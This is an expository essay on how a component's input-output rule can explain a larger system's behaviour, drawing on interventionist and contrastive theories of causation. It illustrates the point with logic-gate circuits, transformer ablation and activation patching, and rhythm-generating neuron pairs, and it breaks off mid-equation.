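# When a component's behaviour matters only inside a larger system: context, contrast and causal explanation

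## Components, interventions and causal relevance

A component is a part of a larger system that takes inputs and gives outputs, such as a logic gate on a chip, a neuron in a brain or an attention head in a language model. Its input-output relation is the rule by which its outputs depend on its inputs, over some range of inputs. This rule can help explain what the whole system does, even if it explains nothing beyond the component's own output when someone studies the component alone. Conversely, a feature that stands out in isolation can make no difference inside the system. Philosophers of science have studied such cases as problems of causal explanation. These cases now matter in practice for interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, because much of that work consists of finding a component and saying what it does.

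A circuit of two logic gates is enough to show the difficulty. Its three inputs, a, b and d, are each 0 or 1. An AND gate takes a and b and gives c, which is 1 only when both a and b are 1. An OR gate takes c and d and gives the circuit's output, which is 1 when at least one of c and d is 1.

c = a AND b

out = c OR d

Suppose an experimenter sets c to a value she chooses. When d = 0, the output equals c, so she can switch it on and off. When d = 1, the output is 1 whatever she does to c. The AND gate follows the same rule in both cases. Only d differs, and it is not connected to the AND gate.

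### Causal models and interventions

We can state this exactly with a causal model, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a set of mechanisms. Each mechanism is a function that computes one variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called that variable's parents. The circuit has five variables, and the two equations above are the mechanisms for c and out. The inputs have no parents, so their mechanisms are constants. To run the model, we start with the input values and compute each remaining variable once its parents' values are known.

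Intervening on a variable overrides its mechanism. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, one replaces the variable's equation with one that sets it to a constant and leaves every other equation alone. Setting `c` to 1 therefore means replacing `c = a AND b` with `c = 1`, while `out = c OR d` stays the same. The inputs `a` and `b` keep their values, but nothing depends on them any longer. The procedure makes sense only if the mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that one can disrupt any of them without disturbing the rest.

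Observing c without intervening on it is weaker evidence that c is causally relevant. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, and moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, a neuron that is active whenever a language model refuses a request may share a cause with the refusal without contributing to it.

Outside simple circuits, deciding which manipulations count as interventions takes some care. The philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) is a standard statement of the interventionist account of causation, worked out conditions for this with Christopher Hitchcock. An intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y must fully control X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by a route that avoids X, as happens when patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, not because of what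 the pill contained. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the path that runs through X to Y.

The criterion for causation is then short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention that would change E, or the probabilities of its values, by changing C. A factor is causally relevant to an effect, accordingly, when some change to it by intervention would change the effect under stated conditions. The conditions belong in the definition because the difference that one cause makes usually depends on the values of the others. For the circuit, the effect of switching c from 0 to 1 is

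out(set c = 1, given d) − out(set c = 0, given d)

which comes to 1 − 0 = 1 when d = 0 and to 1 − 1 = 0 when d = 1.

Woodward's definition of a direct cause is deliberately weak. It requires only that changing one variable would change the other while interventions hold the remaining variables at *some* value. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, illustrates the reason with a car. A full tank makes no difference to whether the motor starts when the battery is dead, but it would be odd to deny for that reason that fuel is a cause of starting. Likewise, c is a direct cause of the output, even though its value makes no difference to the output when d = 1. General causal relevance differs from relevance under the conditions that actually hold, and much confusion about components comes from failing to distinguish them.

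The definition is also relative to a choice of variables. Eberhardt constructs two models over three observed variables and two hidden ones. In one model x acts directly on z and in the other it does not, yet every surgical intervention on the observed variables (one that cuts a variable off from its usual causes) gives the same results in both. Telling the models apart requires bringing in the hidden variables. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, complains that Woodward says little about what variables are. He proposes dividing the system into well-defined sub-systems and giving each a variable for its physical state at the relevant time, but admits that for some systems, such as water going down rapids, no single division stands out as right. Logic gates are easy to divide in this way. Neural networks are an intermediate case, because their arithmetic comes in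 definite units but those units are not guaranteed to be the ones an explanation needs.

### Three claims about one component

Someone who reports that the AND gate "matters" to the circuit may mean any of three things.

She may mean that the gate's output depends on its input, in the sense that changing a or b would change c for some value of the other input. This is the input-output claim. It does not refer to d or to the OR gate, and an experimenter can establish it in four trials with the gate on a bench. Like other causal generalisations, it holds only over a range, just as a spring obeys Hooke's law only until it is stretched too far. The gate follows its rule at the voltages it was designed for.

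Or she may mean that the gate's activity on this occasion affected the output. The activity claim is about the value c just took. To test it, one changes c, leaves a, b and d as they were, and checks whether the output changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) draws much the same distinction between "influence" and "causation". Influence relates variables, as when the amount of water a plant gets influences how tall it grows, while causation relates events, as when a particular drought caused a particular famine. The simple test for activity can miss a cause. Suppose a second gunman would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, so the test finds no effect, even though the first gunman's shot killed him. Interventionists can get the right verdict by holding fixed that the second gunman did not fire, and then varying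 whether the first did.

The remaining possibility is that the output is what it is because the gate follows this rule rather than another. To test this, one replaces the AND gate with a gate of a different type and runs the circuit again on the same inputs. As Eberhardt notes, Woodward's book allows only interventions that set a variable to a value and cut it off from its causes, and swapping a gate is not obviously one of those. There are two ways to handle this. One is to admit a wider class of operations on models, as Geiger and colleagues do. One of their examples turns an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs agree, into an AND gate. The other is to add a variable r for the type of gate and write c = r(a, b), so that swapping the gate just means setting r. Hall's advice about variables seems to permit this, since a gate's internal wiring is as much a physical state of it as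 its voltage.

One of the claims can be true while another is false, even in a circuit this small. The table lists four of the eight possible inputs. The last two columns show the output after an experimenter flips c, and the output after she replaces the AND gate with a second OR gate.

| a | b | d | c | out | out with c flipped | out with OR in place of AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
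| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input-output claim is true in every row because it describes the gate, not the row. When a and b are both 1 and d is 0, the gate's activity matters, because flipping c would turn the output off. It doesn't matter that the gate follows the AND rule rather than the OR rule, because an OR gate would have given the same c. When only a is 1, both the activity and the rule matter, but if d is also 1, neither does.

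A little algebra covers all the cases. Hall writes an OR gate as a sum, which for this circuit gives out = c + d − cd. Let f be the rule that the gate follows and g some alternative. Then

out under f − out under g = [f(a, b) − g(a, b)] × (1 − d)

The rule makes a difference only when both factors are nonzero. The factor in square brackets is zero when the two rules give the same output for the inputs received, and the factor (1 − d) is zero when d alone settles the output. With OR as the alternative, the rule makes a difference for two of the eight possible inputs. With NAND, whose output is always the opposite of AND's, it makes a difference for four. So whether the rule makes a difference also depends on the contrast, which is the alternative rule it is compared with.

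On any single occasion, the rule claim is stronger than the activity claim. The gate can affect the output only through c, so if the rule matters, the activity matters too. The converse fails, as the row with a = b = 1 and d = 0 shows. Knowing that c = 1 kept the output on also doesn't tell us whether an AND gate, an OR gate or a bare wire from a produced it. Most explanations that name a component make the stronger claim, because they cite what the component computes.

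The central thesis is that whether a component's rule explains what a system does, in this stronger sense, depends on the system as well as the component: which inputs arrive, what happens to the output, whether another part would have done the same job and, in trained systems, how the parts developed together. If the AND gate is taken out of the circuit, its rule no longer has a system output to explain. The rule still explains the gate's own output. Given 1 and 0, the gate returns 0, whereas an OR gate would have returned 1. But this explanation is close to trivial because it only restates one line of the rule.

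Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant has the same form. On the interventionist account, the pills are explanatorily irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The pills are still chemically active, and in a woman who could otherwise become pregnant, the same chemistry would help explain why she did not.

Not all parts depend on their context in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt a distinction between aggregates and organised mechanisms. In an aggregate such as a sandpile, each grain adds its own mass wherever it lies, so one can learn what it will contribute by weighing it alone. The parts of a mantel clock, an organised mechanism, contribute only through their arrangement and timing. The thesis applies to the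 extent that a system resembles the clock, and how closely a neural network does is largely an empirical question.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer typically has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which may come one after the other or side by side (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*).

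The attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then outputs a weighted sum of the vectors it extracts from them. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single entry in the output vector of a layer or block.

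Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at a position instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. If x₀ is the vector at the start and h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of the components in order, the stream after k components is

x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

and the next component reads from that sum, usually after a rescaling. At the end the model converts the final sum into a score for each possible token, and the scores into probabilities.

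This has two consequences for the rule claim. First, a head in a late layer receives the sum of all earlier contributions, and its own weights determine which parts of the sum affect it. It has no dedicated connection to an earlier head like the one from the AND gate to the OR gate. Second, a contribution to the stream need not change what the model does. When the other components have already put one token far ahead of the rest, a further push in the same direction doesn't change the top choice, much as c has no effect once d is 1.

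Mueller and colleagues treat a network's whole computation as a causal graph whose nodes include neurons and attention heads. This graph is a legitimate causal model, but it is unwieldy, so researchers look for a circuit or a simpler causal model that the network implements. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that they propose to explain one behaviour, while simpler causal models are the subject of causal abstraction.

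A network is far better suited to experiments of this kind than a brain. Geiger and colleagues observe that only the computing power the tools require limits what one can record or alter in it. Not everyone has accepted that such alterations count as interventions. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that one cannot manipulate attention weights surgically, because one cannot hold the other variables in the network constant at the same time. This requirement is too strict, because Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions let the variables between a cause and its effect change, since the cause has its effect through them. Software can also overwrite one value without changing any other rule in the network.

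### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the model on an input, replaces the component's output with a stand-in, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The stand-in may be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input, and the result can depend on the choice.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, keeps a component's output from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. For example, the first prompt could be about which city the Colosseum is in, and the second about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. If inserting a head's output from the first run makes "Rome" more likely in the second, the difference between the head's two outputs affects the answer. Geiger and colleagues class patching as an interchange intervention, which uses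 only values that the component produces for some actual input. Replacing the output with zeros, by contrast, may give the component a value it never produces.

Mueller and colleagues give a single formula for the quantity that researchers commonly measure in both procedures, the indirect effect. Let m be some measure of the model's output on input x, such as the probability of the correct token, let z₁ be the component's normal output and z₂ the replacement. Then

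indirect effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, after setting z to z₂)

Both procedures set a component's output without examining its rule, so they bear most directly on the activity claim. They test the rule claim only in a limited way, because replacing an output with the same constant on every input amounts to comparing the component's rule with a rule that always gives that constant. The logic circuit shows how much this comparison can miss. When a = 1, b = 0 and d = 0, c and the output are both 0. Ablating the AND gate with zero changes nothing, because c is already 0, so a researcher who tried only this would conclude that the gate played no part. But the output turns on if we patch in the value of c from a run with a = b = 1, or if we replace the AND gate with an OR gate.

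## The contrasts inside a causal explanation

Ablating the AND gate to a constant 0 gave a different result from replacing it with an OR gate because the two tests compare the gate with different alternatives. We can say whether the gate makes a difference only after we specify an alternative.

Many philosophers hold that a request for a causal explanation has the form "why this rather than that?", even when the speaker leaves out the second half. They disagree about whether the alternatives belong only to explanation, as a way of picking out the causes that interest us, or are also part of causation itself.

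### Alternatives to the effect

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, considers the question of why Adam ate the apple. It could mean why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. People seldom spell it out, since the context usually makes it obvious.

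He represents a why-question as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives. R is a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer, such as a preceding event or a person's motive. Someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears R to P and X. If another member of X is also true, the question doesn't arise, so it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if they both have it.

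Changing the contrast class X can stop an answer from explaining anything, even if the facts of the case stay the same. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, though most of them never do. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Suppose the question instead compares him with the other members of his country club, all of whom also had untreated syphilis. Then his syphilis doesn't explain why he has paresis and they don't, and there may be no better answer.

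On this account, a good answer favours P over the rest of X, and it can do so while making P less likely. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which, including P, have a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers P's probability to 0.090 but leaves each of the other 999 outcomes with about 0.0009, so P is now about a hundred times as probable as any rival. Van Fraassen offered no exact measure of favouring, and he was less confident in this part of his theory than in the triple.

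Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a more definite requirement. His main example is a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to store enough food. Both are causes. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India had one when other countries that also suffered a drought did not.

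According to Lipton, to explain why E happened rather than F, we must cite a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. Philosophers call this the difference condition. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, provided that Jones didn't have syphilis. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for an earlier difference between them.

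He argues for the difference condition by showing where two simpler accounts fail. The first explains E and adds that E ruled out F. This can't explain why Smith rather than Jones got the disease, because Smith's disease did not protect Jones. The second, proposed by David Lewis, cites something that helped to bring about E but would have played no part in bringing about F if F had happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, and Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass his test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. The difference condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation, because the Oxford invitation is a counterpart.

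Lipton admits that he cannot say in general what makes one cause the counterpart of another. The idea fits badly when there is only one case. When a field deflects a particle, for example, the alternative is the straight path the same particle would have taken without the field. For components, the difficulty of identifying counterparts largely disappears. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and that we compare Smith with Jones because we can't rerun Smith's life. With a circuit, we can put the same inputs through the same wiring twice, changing only the gate, so we don't need to decide which parts of two different cases correspond.

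### Alternatives to the cause

Adam's pear and India's better years are alternatives to effects, but causes have alternatives too. Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, observed that philosophers had studied contrast in causal claims almost entirely separately from contrast in explanations. He proposed a single account of both, based on the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects.

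A later paper, Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, illustrates the view with a golfer who slices her drive. The ball flies far to the right, bounces off a tree and drops into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than if she had not swung at all, but less likely than if she had hit the ball cleanly. Hitchcock denies that either comparison is the objectively correct one. The slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging but not relative to a clean hit, which is why we can also say that the ball went in despite the slice.

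Emphasis can have the same effect. Susan stole a bicycle and the police arrested her. We may agree that her *stealing* the bicycle caused the arrest, while denying that her stealing the *bicycle* caused it. If she had bought the bicycle, the police would not have arrested her, but if she had stolen something else, they still would have.

In the terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, van Fraassen's work inspired the form "c causes e rather than e*", and Hitchcock's supports "c rather than c* causes e". Jonathan Schaffer combined the two in 2005. On his view, causation relates four things:

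c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Lipton's account is compatible with the traditional picture, on which causation is a relation between two things and the oxygen and the spark both cause the fire. Contrast matters only when we choose which cause to cite. Van Fraassen also treats this choice as a matter of explanation, but he takes no firm view of causation and lets the network of causes be whatever structure of relations science describes. Hitchcock and Schaffer, however, think that "c causes e" is incomplete until someone supplies an alternative.

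No experiment on a circuit could decide between these positions, because Lipton and Schaffer would agree about the result of every swap. They differ over how to describe the results. Suppose that replacing an AND gate with a gate that follows one rule changes what the circuit does, while replacing it with a gate that follows another rule does not. Lipton could say that the AND gate's rule is a cause that explains one contrast but not the other. Schaffer would say that there are two causal claims, one true and one false.

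The four-place form is still useful for claims about components because it specifies which alternatives make a difference. On the interventionist criterion, a factor is causally relevant if some change to it would change the effect. Any such change is from one value to another, but the criterion doesn't require us to name those values. If we know which alternatives make a difference, we can work out whether a component is causally relevant, but we can't work out the alternatives from its relevance alone.

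*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* rejects the thesis that the truth of an explanatory sentence depends on a contrast fixed by the context in which someone utters it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) reports a milder version of the thesis, on which contrast may affect only whether a sentence is appropriate, not whether it is true. This dispute concerns sentences that leave the contrasting alternatives unstated, so a researcher can avoid it by stating them.

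### Comparing two rules for one component

Suppose that a component follows a rule f, and that we want to know what difference it makes that it follows f rather than some other rule f′. Let S be the surrounding system, and write S[f](x) for what the whole system does on input x when the component follows f. Let D be the range of inputs, including how often each one occurs, and let m be the measure of the effect. The effect of the swap is

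Δ = E over x from D of [m(S[f](x)) − m(S[f′](x))]

where E stands for the expected value, an average in which more frequent inputs count for more. To find Δ, we run the system on each input with both rules in turn, subtract, and average.

The rules f and f′ take the places of c and c*, and the measure m determines the contrast in the effect. Lipton's thermometer shows why the choice of m matters. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Measuring only the mercury's height would not tell us whether the glass broke. The formula also makes S and D explicit, while the four-place form leaves them in the background. For a single famine, this background is just the circumstances at the time, but a component operates repeatedly in varying circumstances, so we have to say which ones we mean.

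Because Δ is an average of signed differences, changes in opposite directions can cancel. We should therefore also give the share of inputs on which the measured output changes. When the output is 0 or 1, the relation between the two numbers is simple. Let p be the share of inputs on which only f turns the output on, and q the share on which only f′ does. Then

Δ = p − q

share changed = p + q

and from these two numbers we can recover both p and q.

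We can see how the verdict depends on the system by comparing the AND gate with four replacements: a bare wire that copies a, a broken gate that always gives 0, a NAND gate and an OR gate. We first study the gate alone, with its four possible inputs equally frequent, and measure its own output c. We then put it back in the circuit, in a setting where b is always 1, d is always 0, and a is 0 or 1 equally often, and measure the circuit's output instead.

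| Replacement for AND | Alone: share changed | Alone: Δ | In place: share changed | In place: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy a | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| always 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| NAND | 1 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Alone, AND differs from "copy a" only when a = 1 and b = 0, and from "always 0" only when both inputs are 1, so it is equally far from both replacements. Inside the circuit, a = 1 and b = 0 never occur together, while both inputs are 1 half the time. Replacing the gate with a wire from a therefore never changes the output, but replacing it with a gate that always outputs 0 changes the output in half of the runs. The gate follows the same rule in both columns of results. In this circuit, that rule helps explain why the output is sometimes on rather than always off. It does not explain why the circuit behaves as it does rather than as it would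 with a wire from a, because the two behaviours are identical.

Swapping AND for NAND shows why Δ is not enough. Since b is always 1, AND outputs a and NAND outputs the opposite of a. The output is on half the time with either gate, so Δ is 0 even though the swap changes the output on every run.

We can't in general get the in-place figures by taking the figures for the gate alone and scaling them down. The earlier algebra for this circuit gives

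Δ = E over x from D of [(f(a, b) − f′(a, b)) × (1 − d)]

If d varies independently of a and b, this equals the average difference between the two rules multiplied by the probability that d = 0, but otherwise it may not. Suppose a and b take their four combinations equally often, and another part of the system sets d to 1 exactly when a and b are both 1. Then d is 0 three-quarters of the time, and AND, considered alone, differs from "always 0" on a quarter of inputs, so multiplying gives 3/16. The true value is 0, because d is 1 on the only input where the rules differ.

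A nonzero Δ also doesn't show that the rule made a difference on any particular run. Hitchcock describes two gunmen who shoot independently at a Ming vase, each with a one-half chance of hitting it. The second gunman's shot raises the probability that the vase will shatter from 0.5 to 0.75, but he misses and the first gunman hits, so the second gunman's shot was not a cause of the shattering. Likewise, replacing AND with "always 0" has a Δ of 1/2 in the setting above, but the swap changes nothing on runs where a = 0. To tell whether the rule made a difference on a single run, we need the result of the swap on that run's input.

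The alternative also has to be specific enough. *Causation and contrast classes* presents a version of the four-place view in which c* and e* are replaced by whole classes of alternatives. Causation is then well defined only in uniform cases, where all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. Comparing AND with "any other rule" often fails this test. A gate with two binary inputs can follow any of sixteen rules. When a = 1, b = 0 and d = 0, eight of the fifteen alternatives to AND would turn the output on and seven would leave it off. It is then neither true nor false that the output is off because the gate follows AND rather than some other rule. Averaging over all fifteen alternatives would hide this split.

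### Whether contrasts only reflect the questioner's interests

Van Fraassen argues that which scientifically relevant factors are also explanatorily relevant depends on context. He takes an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician gives the cause of a road death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner holds the brakes fixed and considers a road with a better view, while the carriage-builder holds the view fixed and considers a car with better brakes.

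But interests affect which question someone asks, not what the correct answer is. Given the state of the road, whether better brakes would have prevented the death doesn't depend on the carriage-builder's livelihood. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether a gate is important will get the same Δ once they have agreed on f, f′, S, D and m. Van Fraassen compares explanation to being older, which is always relative to someone else, to argue that even a complete body of information is not yet an explanation. The comparison also supports the reply to the charge of relativism, because we can choose to compare Anna with Ben, but that choice doesn't determine whether she is older than him.

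A harder version of the objection is that context also decides what stays the same when we imagine the alternative. Van Fraassen describes two people talking about a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One says if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. The other knows Tom is cautious and says there would be no explosion, because Tom would have disconnected the fuse first. Each holds a different fact fixed, and neither seems wrong. Van Fraassen infers that science neither contains nor implies such conditional claims, except those that are true in every context.

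For a gate in a circuit, the causal model removes this ambiguity. We change the gate's rule, leave every other rule alone, and recompute the values. We could also ask what the circuit would have done if its designer had chosen an OR gate to begin with. That question is valid too, but she might then have wired the rest differently, so it compares two whole systems, and S would no longer be the same on both sides of the formula. The distinction matters more for trained networks, where a different component early in training could have led the other parts to develop differently.

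Contrasts by themselves also do not restrict what counts as an answer. Van Fraassen's relation R is so permissive that even a witch's spell can count as relevant to why an electrical conductor warped. He rules out such answers only at a later stage, when evaluating them. Anyone who wants the answer to be a matter of fact therefore has to fix the kind of relevance as well as the contrasts. The interventionist criterion does this by treating a spell as causally irrelevant to the warping if casting it makes no difference to the conductor.

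Context still has a small role. Some philosophers hold that once we have fully specified a fact and its alternatives, only one kind of explanation can be correct, while others allow the kind to vary between disciplines. Van Fraassen's example of blood circulation supports some variation. The blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and it circulates in order to bring oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, someone who asks why a circuit's output is on may want to know the gate's rule, the voltages, or why someone installed an alarm. Context helps determine which variables belong in the model, but it doesn't change what happens when we intervene on them.

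### Choosing an alternative worth testing

A critic may accept all this and still object that such a relative notion cannot guide research. One small gate has fifteen replacement rules, and there is no limit on the choice of D, so a researcher who wants a component to look important can probably find a comparison that makes it look that way.

Biologists face a similar choice. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, describes how an event that depends on countless factors can have an explanation that mentions only one or two. In one account she discusses, based on the work of the philosopher of biology Kenneth Waters, the cause to cite depends on the population we compare the individual with. Suppose a fruit fly has red eyes, and eye colour depends on both genes and the temperature at which flies grow up. If we compare the fly with purple-eyed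 flies whose only other difference is at one place in their genes, the gene is the cause to cite. If we compare it with flies that share its genes but grew up at other temperatures, the temperature is the cause to cite. The causal facts about the fly are the same in both comparisons, and a geneticist who names the population makes a claim that others can check.

Philosophers have also defended Schaffer's form for use outside metaphysics. In *Contrastive causation in the law*, Schaffer suggests that stating the contrasts can help a lawyer make a causal question more explicit. In *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, Weber and De Bal (2015) conclude that scientists would gain from treating causation as a four-place relation, although the benefit differs between law, genetics and physics. These are philosophers' arguments about how such fields should state their claims, not evidence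 that researchers who use the form make more discoveries.

Lipton gives a more practical reason for naming the alternative. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many that the car needs to run, and removing one of those might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves out the causes that both conditions share, so the mechanic can use it to find the fault.

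We can choose f′ based on the claim under test. Suppose someone claims that a circuit works as it does because the gate computes a conjunction, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. The replacement should then keep as much of the gate's behaviour as possible but drop the conjunction, as "copy a" does. If the swap changes nothing, as in the setting where b is always 1, the claim is too strong for that setting. Replacing the gate with "always 0" tests the weaker claim that the circuit needs the gate to give 1 on some inputs, so a researcher who reported only this swap would not have shown that the circuit needs a conjunction.

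Franklin-Hall's own proposal leads in the same direction. She thinks that a good explanation is economical, meaning that it gives the event we want to explain a lot of stability for how much it says. She measures how much an explanation says by the number of ways the world might be that it excludes. For the gate, "it computes AND" excludes fifteen of the sixteen possible rules, while "it passes a on when b is 1" excludes only twelve. As long as b stays at 1, both descriptions account for the circuit's output equally well, so the one that says less is better. If b began to vary, the extra detail might be worth including. Franklin-Hall allows that several explanations of one event can be equally economical, with context highlighting one or another of them, but on her view the selection of causes is still far from arbitrary.

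Interpretability researchers face the same kind of relativity when they decide what a network's components are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses sparse autoencoders, tools that re-describe a network's activity using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The number of units depends on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to say which set is the true one. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one, and they recommend judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their main support comes from biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating any of these levels as the only real one. The comparison makes their position reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that some networks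 have a best division. The position also gives no rule for choosing when one division predicts better and another is easier to intervene on.

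## How a property that does nothing alone can decide what a system does

As the swap of an AND gate for a bare wire showed, a difference between components on the bench can have no effect in a circuit. But a difference too small to matter on the bench, or one that never appears there, can also decide what the whole system does.

### A small difference just before a threshold

Suppose two versions of a part get the same input, and one outputs 0.49 and the other 0.51. An engineer testing them on a bench treats outputs within 0.05 of each other as equal, so she records the versions as equivalent. In the finished system, the next part outputs 1 if it receives at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The system outputs 0 with the first version and 1 with the second.

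With a stricter tolerance of 0.01, her test would distinguish these two versions but still miss a pair that output 0.498 and 0.502. It would also separate 0.10 from 0.12, although the threshold turns both into 0. Even 0.10 and 0.40, which look very different when the component is tested alone, both become 0. No single tolerance matches the threshold, because a tolerance measures only how far apart two outputs are, not whether they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

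How often the difference matters depends on the inputs that the system supplies. Let f(x) be the output of the first version on input x, and let the second version always output 0.02 more. Swapping them changes the system's output only when the threshold falls between the two values, so

share changed = share of inputs x with 0.48 ≤ f(x) < 0.5

If the values of f(x) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is 2%. If the system supplies only inputs for which f(x) is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the share rises to 20%. If f(x) never rises above 0.4, the swap has no effect. In all three cases, the difference is 0.02 when the component is tested alone.

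### Two silent neurons that make a rhythm

An engineer with a good enough meter could measure the gap between 0.49 and 0.51, but some properties don't affect a part's output until the system supplies a particular kind of input.

Inhibition lowers a neuron's voltage, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Some neurons fire when the inhibition ends, an effect physiologists call postinhibitory rebound. One possible cause is the H current, an inward current that switches on slowly at low voltage and then pushes the voltage back up. If nothing inhibits such a neuron, it cannot rebound and may stay silent indefinitely.

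A half-centre oscillator consists of two neurons, or two groups of neurons, that inhibit each other and take turns firing. The idea goes back to the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe how he cut the sensory nerves from a cat's hindlimbs in 1911 and found that the spinal cord could still drive a stepping rhythm. He proposed that the cord contains one centre for bending the limb and another for straightening it, each inhibiting the other. He argued against each centre being rhythmic by itself. He also saw that mutual inhibition might not produce a rhythm, because one centre could keep the other silent. For the centres to alternate, either the active one had to tire or the inhibited one had to rebound, but he could not explain how single cells would do either.

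For two neurons, A and B, that both have an H current, the cycle runs as follows:

1. A fires and inhibits B. B's voltage drops and B stays silent.
2. The low voltage slowly switches on B's H current, which pushes B's voltage up again. Meanwhile, A's firing may weaken.
3. B starts to fire and inhibits A, so A falls silent.
4. A's H current now builds up while B's switches off, and the same steps follow with the roles reversed.

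The third step can happen in two ways. A neuron inhibits its partner only while its voltage is above a certain level, the synaptic threshold. In "release", A's voltage falls below the threshold first, and B fires because the inhibition has stopped. In "escape", B's voltage rises above the threshold while A is still active, and B shuts A off.

Donald Perkel and Brian Mulloney modelled the role of rebound in such pairs in 1974. Wang and Rinzel later identified release and escape mathematically in *Alternating and Synchronous Rhythms in Reciprocally Inhibitory Model Neurons* (1992). They used a minimal model of a cell that rebounds but does not oscillate on its own. When they connected two such cells by inhibition that followed the other cell's voltage without delay, the cells alternated.

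Living neurons can do the same. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) used drugs to block the usual inputs to pairs of neurons from the crab's stomach nervous system. The neurons went silent, with resting voltages between −65 and −55 millivolts. The experimenters then connected each pair through a dynamic clamp, a computer that reads both voltages, calculates the current that a simulated synapse or membrane channel would carry, and injects that current into the cells. Once the computer supplied mutual inhibition and an H current, the pair could fire in alternating bursts. In earlier crab experiments with the same method, stable alternation did not appear without the added H current.

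| | Alone | Inhibiting each other |
|---|---|---|
| No rebound current added | silent (crab neurons) | no stable alternation (crab neurons) |
| Rebound present | no rhythm (model cells) | alternation (model cells and crab neurons) |

The entry for rebounding cells alone comes only from the model. Morozova and colleagues recorded the crab neurons as silent before adding the artificial H current, so those recordings do not show what a rebounding crab neuron does by itself.

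A much cruder model shows why all four entries are to be expected. Let time move in steps, and let A and B be 1 when the cell fires and 0 when it is silent. A rebounding cell fires at the next step exactly when it is now silent and inhibited:

A(t + 1) = B(t) AND NOT A(t)

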